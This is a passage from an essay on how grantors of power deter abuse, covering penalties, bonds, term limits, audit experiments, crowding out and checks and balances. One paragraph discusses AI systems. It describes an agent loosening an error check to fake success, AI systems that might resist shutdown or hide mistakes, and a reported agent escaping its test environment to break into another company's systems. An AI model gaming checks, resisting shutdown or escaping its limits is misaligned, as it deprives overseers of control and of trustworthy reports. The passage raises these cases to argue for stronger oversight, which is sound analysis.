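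His subjects probably couldn't tell which kind of king they had, because both would behave the same way. But a king of the second kind could give a court a veto over his decisions that he had no power to take back. The court would sometimes get in his way, just as the accountant gets in the trustee's. If he cared about his subjects' freedom as well as their welfare, he might still think the veto was worth having.

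## Setting incentives for a holder who may be self-interested

Grantors can rarely be certain that a holder is good, but they can try to make it against his interest to abuse his power. Suppose a town's purchasing officer could make £40,000 by steering a contract to a friend, with a 10% chance of being caught and punished. If caught, he would lose his job, pension and good name, which together are worth £500,000 to him. His average loss from the abuse would be £50,000, more than the £40,000 he would gain, so even a self-interested officer like Hume's knave would not steer the contract.

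Let *g* be the holder's gain from an abuse, *p* the chance that someone catches and punishes him, and *V* what he then loses. He can expect no net gain from the abuse as long as *g* is at most *pV*. The economist Gary Becker treated ordinary crime in much the same way in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), weighing offenders' gains against the punishment they can expect.

The holder's decision depends on his own estimate of *p*. If the purchasing officer wrongly thinks he has only a 5% chance of punishment, he will expect to lose £25,000 and will take the money. The condition also covers only self-interest. An officer with a conscience may behave well even when he would profit from abuse, and one who wants to hurt somebody may go ahead even if he expects to lose by it.

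### Why wider powers need larger penalties

Suppose the town then promotes him to finance director, where he could take £200,000 and the chance of punishment is only 5%. To be deterred, he would need at least £4 million to lose, ten times the minimum in his old job. If he still has only £500,000 to lose, his expected loss is £25,000, an eighth of what he could take.

| Post | Gain from abuse (*g*) | Chance of punishment (*p*) | Loss needed to deter him (*V*) |
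|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing officer | £40,000 | 10% | £400,000 |
| Finance director | £200,000 | 5% | £4 million |
| Finance director under much closer monitoring | £200,000 | 40% | £500,000 |
| Finance director who can take at most £25,000 | £25,000 | 5% | £500,000 |

More power tends to raise *g* and lower *p*. The finance director handles more money than the purchasing officer, and more people would pay for his favour. He may also choose the auditors, keep the records and decide whether a potential witness gets promoted. His wider discretion makes abuse harder to recognise too. If the purchasing officer has to accept the lowest bid, anyone can see when he hasn't, but a director who may also consider quality can nearly always give a reason for his choice.

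This doesn't always hold. Newspapers watch mayors more closely than clerks, so *p* may rise with rank. But unless *p* rises as fast as *g*, deterring the holder requires giving him more to lose than before. If he controls the police and the courts, *p* is close to 0, and no penalty written into the law will deter him.

Firms spend a lot on catching dishonest staff, as Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) point out in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*. The simplest economic theories predict that firms will instead spend almost nothing on monitoring and threaten an enormous penalty. This would be cheaper, and a 0.1% chance of losing £40 million is as bad on average as a 10% chance of losing £400,000. Dickens, Katz and colleagues think the most plausible reasons firms don't do this are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. An honest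 person might also refuse a job in which one mistaken accusation could ruin him.

Another weakness of large penalties is that a guilty holder will pay a bribe to avoid them. A director who faces a £4 million loss would give £100,000 to the inspector who catches him. If the inspector accepts, the director's real penalty is £100,000.

### Pay, pensions and bonds

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler consider how to keep people like the inspector honest. Their main remedy is to combine monitoring with pay high enough to make honesty worthwhile. If the law limits what an employer can take from a dishonest official, the employer can still give him something to lose by paying him more than he could earn in another job. If he could earn the same elsewhere, dismissal would cost him little.

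Suppose the purchasing officer faces the £40,000 temptation every year. For simplicity, suppose also that his only punishment would be dismissal and that he could easily find another job at the normal wage. To be deterred, he must then stand to lose £400,000 if dismissed in any year of his career, including the last.

In his final year he has no later wages to lose, so the town must promise him a £400,000 pension on retirement and cancel it if he is dishonest. A year earlier, with interest at 5%, that promise is worth about £381,000 to him, so a premium of £19,000 on that year's wages makes up the difference. The same is true of every year before that, so the town pays him £19,000 a year above the normal wage and £400,000 at the end.

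This is expensive, but an entrance fee can recover the cost. If the officer deposits £381,000 when he takes the job, the town can pay him 5% interest on it, which is about £19,000 a year. When he retires, the town returns the deposit with the final year's interest, a total of £400,000. He has as much to lose as before, and the town has paid only interest. A deposit that someone forfeits for misconduct is called a *bond*.

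Few people have £381,000 to deposit, and a finance director would need about £3.8 million. A town that required such bonds would be choosing its officials from the rich. The town might also be tempted to accuse an honest officer shortly before he retired, because it could then keep his £400,000, so someone independent would have to judge the charge.

Premium pay avoids the first problem, and Dickens and colleagues find that the limits on punishing employees could also explain why firms pay it. It may change who applies as well. *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) cites research by Gagliarducci and Nannicini, who found that higher pay improved the performance of Italian mayors, largely by attracting more competent people. But competent people aren't necessarily honest, and a large salary may appeal to greedy candidates too.

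Becker and Stigler's second proposal was to give enforcers a share of the compensation that victims claim. If an inspector would earn £50,000 by proving a case, an offender has to offer him more than that to drop it. But the same reward gives him a reason to accuse innocent people.

### The last term

Elected politicians rarely post bonds, and much of what they have to lose is the chance of another term. Suppose a mayor has £500,000 at stake, including £350,000 from being re-elected. A 10% chance of punishment costs her £50,000 on average, which is enough to deter a £40,000 abuse. Once she reaches her term limit, she has only £150,000 to lose, so the same chance of punishment costs her £15,000 on average and no longer deters the abuse. Deterring it would then take a chance of punishment of about 27%.

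*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) presents a two-term model in which politicians gain nothing from effort in the second term, so they make as little as they can. Real politicians have less to lose in a last term, but they may still care about prosecution, their reputation or their next job.

Longer terms may help because they postpone the problem. The Argentine Congress has twice assigned term lengths at random. Aruoba and colleagues cite a study by Dal Bó and Rossi in which legislators with longer terms worked harder, apparently because they had more time to enjoy the results. *Federalist No. 57* relied on members thinking ahead to the day when voters would judge them, but a member with a short term may not find it worth starting anything difficult.

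Effort can decline even without a fixed last term. Avidit Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos (2021) worked out how voters should motivate politicians to get the best results over whole careers. Under this approach, a politician's chances of re-election rise with good performance and fall with bad, so successful politicians build up goodwill. First-term politicians are among the hardest-working and the easiest to remove, and both effort and the risk of removal tend to fall the longer they stay. Late-career job security therefore rewards earlier effort, somewhat like Becker and Stigler's pension, but it also makes politicians harder to discipline once they have it.

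### Punishing bad holders and choosing good ones

Voters can use an election to punish the incumbent for what she did or to choose whoever will do better next. Fearon is often read as arguing that they can't do both. Suppose voters threaten to remove any mayor who wastes money. The mayor wastes some, but voters still think there is a 60% chance that she is honest, compared with 50% for her challenger. If they care about the next four years, they will keep her. She can predict this, so the threat doesn't deter her.

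Aruoba and colleagues reply that the conflict disappears if politicians differ in whether they need incentives. Poor results are then also evidence that the mayor is someone who needs them. Voters who only want a better mayor next time will remove her, and the prospect of removal gives a self-interested mayor a reason to behave well.

But if the threat of losing office works, voters find it harder to tell which mayors are good. A self-interested mayor who wants another term will act like an honest one during her first, much as a dishonest trustee keeps accurate books while an accountant is checking them.

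Aruoba and colleagues estimated the size of these effects for American governors with a two-term limit, using job approval ratings to measure performance. In their model, 52% of governors are good and work hard in both terms. The chance of a second term leads 27% of the others to work hard in the first, which raises the share of hard-working first-term governors by 13 percentage points. Voters are 4.2% better off than they would be with a one-term limit. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from better behaviour in the first term, and the rest from re-electing more of the good governors. Bad governors who copy good ones make elections about 30% less effective at selecting good governors.

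Aruoba and colleagues found no significant difference in approval between first-term governors and those in their last term. The hope of re-election improves governors' performance in their first term, but voters have already removed some bad governors before the second. These two effects can cancel out, so a simpler comparison of the two terms would have missed them.

They also estimate that only 42% of bad governors would behave well in their first term even if voters could see exactly how hard they worked. Elections depend partly on luck, which on average favours the incumbent, so a lazy governor may win anyway. These figures assume that every governor is one of two types, and approval ratings would not reflect a theft that nobody had noticed.

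Ashworth and colleagues found that incentives can hide a politician's ability even if she isn't trying to deceive anyone. In their model, politicians don't know how able they are. Suppose an able mayor who makes little effort produces results worth 10, and a less able one produces 4. If both work hard, they produce 14 and 12. Voters are better off this term, but the gap between the mayors shrinks from 6 to 2, so luck can easily hide it. If neither mayor makes much effort in the last term, voters will get 10 or 4, depending on which one they kept.

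Stronger incentives make a politician's ability harder to see only when effort makes up for a lack of ability. For example, a mayor whom civil servants dislike may have to supervise them closely, while a popular one can leave them alone. In other cases effort helps able politicians more, as it might when a mayor designs an ambitious reform and needs civil servants to carry it out. Stronger incentives then make ability easier to see.

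### What replacement can achieve in the long run

Kartik and colleagues ask whether voters who can replace politicians will eventually get politicians who act in their interests. Their model has an endless supply of politicians. Some are good and always work, and the rest are opportunists who like being in office but dislike work. In each period, a voter looks at the incumbent's past results and either keeps her or replaces her with an untried politician, which is the only way to reward or punish her. The incumbent then works or shirks. Voters don't see her effort, but they see a result that depends partly on it and partly on luck.

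Voters can discipline opportunists if effort is a small burden, results reliably reflect effort, and politicians care enough about the future. Suppose a period in office is worth 1, working reduces that by *κ*, and each result is a pass or a fail that correctly reflects effort with probability *a*. Suppose also that a politician values a benefit in the next period at *δ* times the same benefit now. Voters can get an opportunist to work in every period only if *δ* is at least *κ* / (*a* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *κ*)).

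If effort costs 0.3 and results are 90% accurate, *δ* needs to be at least 0.36, so even quite impatient politicians will work. If results are only 60% accurate, it needs to be about 0.94. If the cost of effort then rises to 0.5, the formula gives 1.25, so no politician is patient enough to work.

The main theorem is about *equilibria*, patterns of behaviour in which nobody could do better by acting differently on their own. The same conditions may allow more than one equilibrium.

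| | Do politicians always work? | Do politicians eventually always work? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can discipline opportunists | In some equilibria | In some equilibria but not others |
| Voters can't discipline opportunists | In no equilibrium | In every equilibrium |

Kartik and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which being able to discipline opportunists does not make voters safer. New opportunists sometimes shirk in their first period. Those who stay in office work after that, because voters will dismiss them as soon as they fail. But even politicians who work hard fail occasionally, so good ones eventually lose office too. Each departure brings in a newcomer, who may be another opportunist who shirks.

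Voters may dismiss a politician after a failure even when they think she is more likely to be good than a newcomer. After her first pass, good politicians and opportunists both work, so voters learn nothing new about her type from a later failure. But they expect an opportunist to give up after failing. This expectation is self-fulfilling, because an opportunist who expects dismissal has no reason to keep working. Kartik and colleagues prove that politicians can keep shirking indefinitely only if voters sometimes dismiss someone with a better reputation than a newcomer. They warn governments against routinely replacing civil servants, since officials who expect to lose their jobs anyway have little reason to build a reputation.

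When voters can't discipline opportunists, the opportunists shirk often enough for voters to recognize them from their results. Voters eventually think so badly of each one that they prefer an untried candidate. A good politician may be unlucky and lose office early, but she has some chance of earning a reputation so strong that voters never want to replace her. Because there is always another untried candidate, voters eventually elect a good politician who stays in office.

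This could take a long time. Suppose 10% of newcomers are good and each good one has a 30% chance of staying for ever. Then 3% of newcomers will stay, so voters will need to try about 33 politicians on average to find one who does. If each politician who doesn't stay lasts four years, the search will take roughly 130 years. Kartik and colleagues also show that if good politicians are rare enough and replacing people is easy enough, newly arrived opportunists will almost certainly shirk. Voters could therefore have bad government for most of the search.

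The result also depends on some politicians being good. If they are all opportunists, there is always an equilibrium in which they all shirk for ever. Good politicians also have to stay good, and Bendahan and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that they will. If politicians retire or die, no good one can stay in office for ever, but the share of time that good ones spend in office approaches 100% as careers get longer, provided politicians' concern for the future stays the same. The model assumes that voters think only about the current period and that nobody returns after losing office. Kartik and colleagues don't know whether the guarantee would hold if a single voter planned ahead, or if voters could bring someone back.

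Above all, voters must be able to remove the incumbent in every period, at little cost. In a 2006 model by the economist Roger Myerson, opportunists can shirk forever without being removed if replacing a leader costs too much relative to the chance of finding a good one. The same happens if a leader can refuse to leave. If 10% of newcomers were good, a country that gave its first leader an army loyal only to him would have a 90% chance of being stuck with an opportunist. Opportunists would also have more reason than good leaders to use the army to stay in power.

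The model also doesn't allow for mistakes that later voters can't undo. When a leader shirks, voters lose one period of good government, and the next voter can start again. A leader who loses a war or abolishes elections does much more harm. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have given reasons for shielding some officeholders from removal, but a grantor who does so can't find a good holder by repeatedly replacing bad ones.

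### Holders with nothing to lose

Some people have almost nothing that a grantor can take away. An official may be dying, or may have money abroad and plan to follow it. If *V* is 0, raising *p* doesn't help, because he loses nothing even if punishment is certain. The grantor can still limit what he can take, or require someone else to approve his decisions. The grantor can also remove him, even if the threat of removal doesn't deter him. When Kartik and colleagues add to their model politicians who shirk whatever the consequences, voters who can't discipline the opportunists eventually replace both kinds.

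DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that AI systems lack the personal stakes that help to restrain people who hold power. A scientist who loosens an error check to make a failed simulation look successful knows that he is risking his career, but an AI agent doing the same job has no career to lose. Its operators can retrain it or shut it down, but DeBardeleben regards this as engineering rather than punishment. The law can penalise the company that uses the agent, which gives the company a reason to be careful but doesn't deter the agent. He therefore thinks that an agent's authority should depend on how much it can change and how easily people can undo its actions, and that the process that proposes a sensitive action should not be the only one that approves or audits it.

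DeBardeleben accepts that it may be possible instead to build AI systems that care about staying in operation, so that threats would work on them, but he warns that such systems might resist shutdown or hide their mistakes. His argument doesn't show that AI systems are greedier than people, and a system that wants nothing for itself isn't a knave in Hume's sense. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. DeBardeleben thinks the agent was still pursuing the task OpenAI had given it. If he is right, OpenAI needed stronger limits on what the agent could reach, because there was no private gain for a penalty to outweigh.

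## Checking whether oversight improves or worsens conduct

If penalties deter people in the way Becker and Stigler described, officials should steal less when they are more likely to be caught and punished. But monitors may take bribes, in which case more monitoring would only spread the stolen money among more people. Honest officials may also resent being treated as suspects and stop trying. Economists have tested whether monitoring reduces theft by sending auditors to randomly chosen towns and villages. They have tested whether it makes people try less mainly with laboratory games.

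### Measuring theft from village roads

In late 2003, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had a grant of about $8,800 for the work, more than the village government normally spent in a year, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Government auditors usually visited about 4% of such projects. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) picked some of the villages at random and told them before work began that auditors would definitely come.

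Olken couldn't rely on the officials' own accounts to measure theft, so he sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road. They worked out how much material the road contained, asked suppliers what it cost and asked villagers what the workers had earned. Olken compared the total estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows off trucks even when everyone is honest, so his team also built four short roads to find out how much material normally disappears.

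About 28% of the spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual small chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected auditors. Olken's estimates of the difference vary with the statistical method, and one is only about 5 percentage points and could be due to chance. He settles on about 8 points, a reduction of roughly 30%.

The auditors seem to have been fairly honest. Villages that did better on the auditors' administrative checklist also had less money missing according to the engineers, whose results the auditors never saw. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, so most of the audits' effect apparently came from the threat of being audited.

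About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited, probably because officials weren't certain to be punished. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but usually something like a missing receipt or an unwritten bid, which wouldn't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. They had more to fear from the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings, and from the next election. Olken estimates that where the village head faced re-election within two years, audits brought missing spending down to about 6%. Election dates weren't randomly assigned, though, so those villages may have differed in other ways.

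Officials also benefited in a way the auditors weren't checking. About 30% of the households in Olken's survey had someone in a paid job on the road. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have such a job in villages that expected an audit than in other villages. This looks more like favouritism than trust that relatives will work hard, because relatives of village officials also tended to get the better-paid jobs.

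Olken tested oversight by villagers in the same experiment. Officials had to explain their spending at open meetings before they could get the next instalment of the grant. But people on Java consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decided whom to invite. In randomly chosen villages, Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting, and in some of those villages added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by at most about 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

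The villagers were better at protecting their wages than the road materials. Invitations cut missing spending on unskilled labour by between 14 and 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which accounted for most of the cost. A worker who discovered that officials had pocketed his wages could hope to get them back. Someone who complained about missing gravel would start a quarrel over a road that everyone used, so it was tempting to leave the complaint to a neighbour. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out, which stopped village leaders from giving most of them to their supporters.

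### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery since 2003 to decide which towns to audit. When a town is drawn, 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two there, checking how the mayor has used federal money and whether the clinics and schools listed in the accounts exist. By February 2015 the government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 towns, some of them audited more than once.

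*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared towns that auditors were visiting for the first time with towns they had visited before. Because a lottery chose which towns to audit, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Corruption was about 8% lower in the towns with a past audit.

This effect is smaller than Olken's 8 percentage points. The auditors found that about 30% of the money they examined had gone astray, so an 8% reduction is about 2.4 points. But Avis and colleagues compared towns that all faced the same risk of another audit, so the 8% is only the lasting effect of having already had one. It leaves out any theft that the lottery deterred everywhere.

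Brazilian mayors didn't know how often the government would hold audit lotteries in future, and Avis and colleagues think they judged the risk partly from what happened to them and their neighbours. If they had known the exact risk, a past audit would have given them no reason to fear the next one more. In towns with local media, where a mayor was likely to hear about audits elsewhere, corruption fell by about 7.5% for each additional neighbouring town audited.

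An audit might reduce corruption in several ways. Voters might remove a corrupt mayor, a mayor who wants another term might behave better, or more honest people might run for office. A mayor might also fear prosecution or disgrace, whether or not he can run again. Avis and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and attributed 72% of the reduction to this fear. That share depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors think, but the researchers also found directly that a past audit made a later police crackdown or conviction 20% more likely, so mayors had reason to fear prosecution.

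In the model, a 10% increase in the chance of an audit would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't run again. So the courts can provide some of the discipline that elections no longer provide once mayors reach their term limit.

The audits didn't reduce mismanagement, which fits the earlier point that sanctions do little about ignorance.

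Avis and colleagues describe two other studies that help to explain when audits work. In May 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised each town's risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points. Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig found that the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. That is a large drop for a moderate risk, given that an audit in Indonesia reduced missing spending by about 30%, though the two studies measured different things. In Puerto Rico, Gustavo Bobonis and colleagues found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect disappeared by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazil's politicians, unlike Puerto Rico's, couldn't predict when the auditors would come.

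### Monitoring without punishment

*Monitoring Corruption in Mexico* (Lagunes, 2016) reports that about 63% of building permit applications in the Mexican city of Querétaro contained at least one significant irregularity, but officials rejected only 19% of those. This means that about 51 of every 100 applications had a significant irregularity and were still approved. For example, one developer got permission for a shopping mall by calling it a "conglomerate of stores".

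Lagunes told the officials he would review all the paperwork for 50 new applications, chosen at random. He secretly reviewed another 50 through the city's computer network. For the first few weeks, officials treated the two groups almost identically. After eight weeks, the city's Buildings Secretary received a report on what Lagunes had found and told his staff to be more careful. They then spent longer on applications, found more irregularities and rejected more.

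*Monitoring as a Democratic Imperative* (Lagunes 2015) concludes that monitoring works only when "accompanied by a cracking whip". The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. Lagunes chose the applications at random but did not randomize the warning, which reached the whole office at once. The report listed specific concerns, so officials may have learned what he was looking for. The secretary also doesn't seem to have threatened anyone with a particular penalty. The experiment shows most clearly that officials began to take an outsider's reviews seriously once their boss did.

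A larger experiment in Mexico supports the same conclusion. *Federal and state audits do not increase compliance with a grant program* (2023) reports on 85 municipalities that received money for local infrastructure. The researchers randomly assigned them to a federal audit, a state audit or neither, and found that audits didn't improve compliance with the grant's rules. The audits produced usable evidence and made local administrators expect more audits, but had little effect on how they expected their careers to go. With 85 municipalities in three groups, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but the result is what the deterrence condition implies for officials who expect to lose little.

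In Peru, Lagunes combined monitoring with a threat from the beginning. The anti-corruption group Proética wrote to the mayors of 100 randomly chosen districts to say that it would be watching their public works, and the national comptroller's office wrote to say that it was working with Proética. Another 100 districts received no letters. According to Kamur's summary in *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*, the letters lowered project costs by roughly 15%, and completion rates were similar in both groups (85% with letters and 87% without). The study cost no more than $130,000 and seems to have saved the treasury nearly $9 million. Some of the mayors also had projects that the letters didn't cover. These cost about the same as the covered projects, so officials don't seem to have shifted their theft between projects.

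But no district in Peru got Proética's letters without the comptroller's, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. *Paul Lagunes, The Eye and the Whip* (Taylor, 2023) describes a study in New York City that left out the threat. Lagunes and Yanying Hao checked the tax assessments of 211 properties and found that audits made no difference. They think the assessors may have been honest enough that there was little to find, in which case a threat wouldn't have helped either. Taylor also points out that the experiments can't always show whether officials became more honest or just less wasteful.

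Punishments other than prison can deter theft. The Indonesian officials faced hardly any risk of prosecution, but they still stole less when they expected an audit. An angry village meeting may be enough to deter an official who has to go on living in the village.

Threatening to check on people and never doing it may be worse than making no threat. Hakimov and Kajackaite (2024), in *Breaking bad*, asked people in a large online experiment to report results honestly over many rounds. Few cheated when the experimenters either checked or promised not to. A third group didn't know whether anyone was checking, and those who went several rounds without a check began to cheat. The family should therefore be wary of telling a trustee that an accountant may look at his books if it doesn't intend to hire one. An honest trustee might have kept good accounts because the family asked him to, and might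 stop once he decides that the family was bluffing.

### When control weakens a good motive

*Crowding out* happens when controls or rewards weaken a good motive that would have led to the same conduct. Suppose the family's trustee spends his weekends looking for a better tenant for the farm because he is fond of the child. The family then hires an accountant, and the trustee takes this as an accusation. He still keeps honest books, but he stops spending his weekends looking for a tenant.

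Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a 2006 experiment called *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, started with 120 points, and another, the principal, started with none. The principal received 2 points for every point the agent gave up. The principal could leave the amount to the agent or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Agents decided in advance how much they would give with and without the minimum.

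The average agent behaved differently from a selfish one, who would give nothing if left free and the minimum if controlled. A principal who expected selfishness would therefore always use control.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given without control | Average given under control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |
| 20 | 27 | 25 |

Imposing a minimum made selfish agents give a little more and generous agents give much less. When the minimum was only 5, the principal gained very little from selfish agents, and the average amount she received fell by about half. With a minimum of 20, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Many of the agents who gave less said they saw this control as a sign of distrust.

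The result has replicated only in part. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions four times with different groups of students and published the results in 2012. Control put some agents off, but usually not by enough to outweigh what the principal gained from it. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in 2011 that the bad effect disappeared when the control was not aimed at one agent, or when it protected something that already belonged to the principal. Most audits of public officials meet both conditions. Brazil, for example, used a lottery to choose which towns to audit, and the audits protected public money.

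Bohnet and Baytelman (2007), in *Institutions and Trust*, looked at the motives on both sides. They asked 353 senior executives to imagine a game in which one player could send some of $100 to another. The amount sent was tripled, and the second player could return as much of it as he liked. The sender is like a grantor and the receiver like a holder. In some versions the players could talk or play five rounds, or a sender who felt betrayed could halve what the receiver had. As a measure of generosity, the executives also said how much they would give to a stranger who could return nothing.

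The added safeguards made people more willing to trust and to repay trust. But senders' trust came to depend less on their own generosity, which Bohnet and Baytelman interpret as crowding out. They found no such change in the receivers. So the safeguards seem to have affected why grantors trusted but not why holders repaid that trust, and people usually worry about demoralizing the holders. The executives weren't playing for real money, though, which may have made them more generous.

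The field experiments are better evidence on this point because they measured what officials did with other people's money. Telling village officials to expect an audit reduced missing spending, which would have risen if the warning had turned many honest officials into thieves. Olken could observe only the net effect, so some officials may still have become discouraged. An engineer can measure the gravel in a road but not the extra care that nobody required, so Olken would also have missed the kind of loss that the family suffers when its trustee stops working weekends.

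### How much demoralization would make enforcement a mistake

In *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, Goodin (2000) accepts that Hume's advice is right if good people stay good whatever the rules. He then uses a simplified model of people keeping contracts to ask how far enforcement would have to demoralize them before everyone would be better off without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 100 trustees keep faith without enforcement, and that enforcement would compel half of the other 20 to do so. If it had no effect on the first 80, it would raise the number who keep faith from 80 to 90. But suppose it also turns a quarter of the 80 into knaves, who keep faith only if compelled. There are then 60 faithful trustees and 40 knaves, and enforcement compels half of the knaves, so 80 trustees keep faith in all. That is the same number as without enforcement, even before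 counting the cost of enforcement. If enforcement turns more than a quarter of the faithful into knaves, it does net harm.

Let *f* be the share of people who keep faith without enforcement, *c* the share of knaves whom enforcement compels to keep faith, and *m* the share of the faithful whom enforcement turns into knaves. In general, enforcement worsens conduct overall when *m* is greater than *c*(1 − *f*) / (*f*(1 − *c*)).

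| Keep faith unaided (*f*) | Knaves whom enforcement compels (*c*) | Demoralization at which the benefit disappears (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 6% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% |

Weak enforcement is therefore the dangerous kind, especially among people who are mostly honest, because it can insult everyone while compelling hardly anyone. Strong enforcement can't do net harm in this model once *c* is at least as large as *f*, because even if every faithful trustee became a knave, it would compel at least as many people as were faithful before. This is a second reason, besides Lagunes's, to avoid monitoring without enforcement.

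A penalty can worsen the conduct it is meant to prevent. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described a well-known example in 2000, in which six day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. Parents continued to come late after the centres dropped the fine.

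That last result shows that even a temporary trial of enforcement can do lasting harm. Suppose enforcement turns 10% of the 80 faithful trustees into knaves. While enforcement is in place, 86 trustees keep faith, up from 80. But if the family later drops it and the demoralized trustees don't recover, only 72 will keep faith.

The model probably makes demoralization look worse than it usually is, because it counts everyone who loses a good motive as someone who betrays their trust. Falk and Kosfeld's agents mostly became less generous, and a trustee who stops working weekends still isn't stealing. If ten such trustees together cost the families they serve as much as one thief, far more than a quarter of the faithful trustees would have to become demoralized before enforcement was a mistake.

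### Whether constraints or politics make knaves

The economist Bruno Frey applied crowding out to whole constitutions in 1997. He argued that a constitution that treats people as knaves drives out their civic virtue. He wanted citizens to be able to overturn laws by referendum and to propose laws that their representatives opposed, instead of relying on second chambers and separated powers. This leaves politicians with a lot of discretion between referendums. Pettit has suggested a compromise in which officials first face gentle checks that appeal to their sense of duty, and face harsher ones only if the gentle ones fail.

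Defenders of Hume's maxim have replied that politics makes knaves under any constitution. A candidate always has to win votes and satisfy a party, and someone who does this for twenty years may get used to telling people what they want to hear. If so, a politician without constraints wouldn't keep the virtue he started with. They also claim that constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does. This could happen through habit, as Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things. An official who has to publish his expenses every month may begin to feel that padding them would be shameful. In Goodin's model, *m* would then be negative, because enforcement would turn knaves into faithful officials.

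There is some support for the claim about power, though not for the claim about politics in particular. Many of the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments behaved worse when they got more power, although they had no controls to resent. The claim about virtue has less support. Brazilian mayors stole less after an audit, but Avis and colleagues attribute most of the drop to fear of the law. The Indonesian officials didn't seem to become more scrupulous about hiring their relatives.

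The evidence settles the practical disagreement better than the moral one. Audits can reduce theft even where corruption is common and the auditors might be corrupt, and Frey's worry isn't a good reason for a government to stop auditing people who spend its money. But nearly all of these studies observed officials while they could still be audited, so they can't show whether any of the officials had learned to care about acting honestly.

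A government could find out more by ending audits in some randomly chosen towns after ten years and comparing them with towns that had never had any. If Frey is right, officials in the formerly audited towns should steal more, because the audits will have made them less honest. If constraints cultivate virtue, they should steal less. The comparison would have to continue long enough for the officials to be sure the auditors weren't coming back.

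## Deciding who oversees the overseers

The auditors who checked village roads in Indonesia seem to have been fairly honest. If they had sold clean reports to village officials, the government would have needed someone to audit the auditors. A family runs the same risk when it hires an accountant to watch the trustee of a child's money. She is useful only if she can reverse his dealings or get him dismissed. But that gives her power over him and the money, and she could demand a bribe by threatening to block everything he does. If the family hires a second accountant to watch her, it will have to worry about that one too.

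Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards comes from a satire in which husbands lock up their wives and the wives corrupt the guards first. Plato was more hopeful. In the *Republic*, Glaucon agrees with Socrates that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) compares the two views and points out that if every guardian needs another guardian, there are never enough guardians to enforce anything.

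### Hobbes's endless series of judges

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists the beliefs that he thought destroy states. One is that the sovereign, the person or assembly with the highest power, must obey the law. Hobbes argued that putting the law above the sovereign also puts a judge there who can punish the sovereign, which makes the judge a new sovereign. By the same reasoning, the new sovereign needs a judge too, and so on without end. He concluded that someone must hold power whom nobody else can punish.

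The economist Gordon Tullock made a similar point in 1987 about constitutions meant to restrain governments. He wrote that something has to enforce the rules, and that whatever enforces them "is itself unbounded".

Hobbes also rejected dividing power between several bodies. If one body controlled taxes, one man commanded the army, and new laws needed the consent of both and of a third body, he thought the result would be three factions rather than one state. He compared it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side.

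Hobbes's argument about judges works only if the overseers form a line, where the last one must be unchecked. But someone lower down could oversee the last one, making the line a circle. Hobbes would probably reply that nobody in a circle can settle a dispute, and he thought civil wars begin when disputes can't be settled.

Even if someone has to be unchecked, it needn't be the ruler. A final court that can strike down laws but can't spend money or command soldiers is less dangerous than a king who can do all three, so *H* in the family's test is smaller.

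### Ambition against ambition

In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison described a government whose parts oversee one another. He thought officials in each branch needed both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. The president's veto is one such means. The motive comes from tying officials' interests to the powers of their office, so that ambition is "made to counteract ambition". A senator who cares nothing for liberty may still fight a president who ignores the Senate, because he would lose influence if the Senate did.

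The branches of government can check one another only if they don't depend on each other. Madison therefore wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no control over their pay. He made an exception for appointing judges, because the job needs unusual qualifications.

Madison also adjusted for differences in strength between the branches. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch of a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses elected by different methods. He thought the executive was weaker and needed the veto to defend itself. The federal and state governments would also check each other. Madison still regarded elections as the main control on government, and called the other arrangements "auxiliary precautions".

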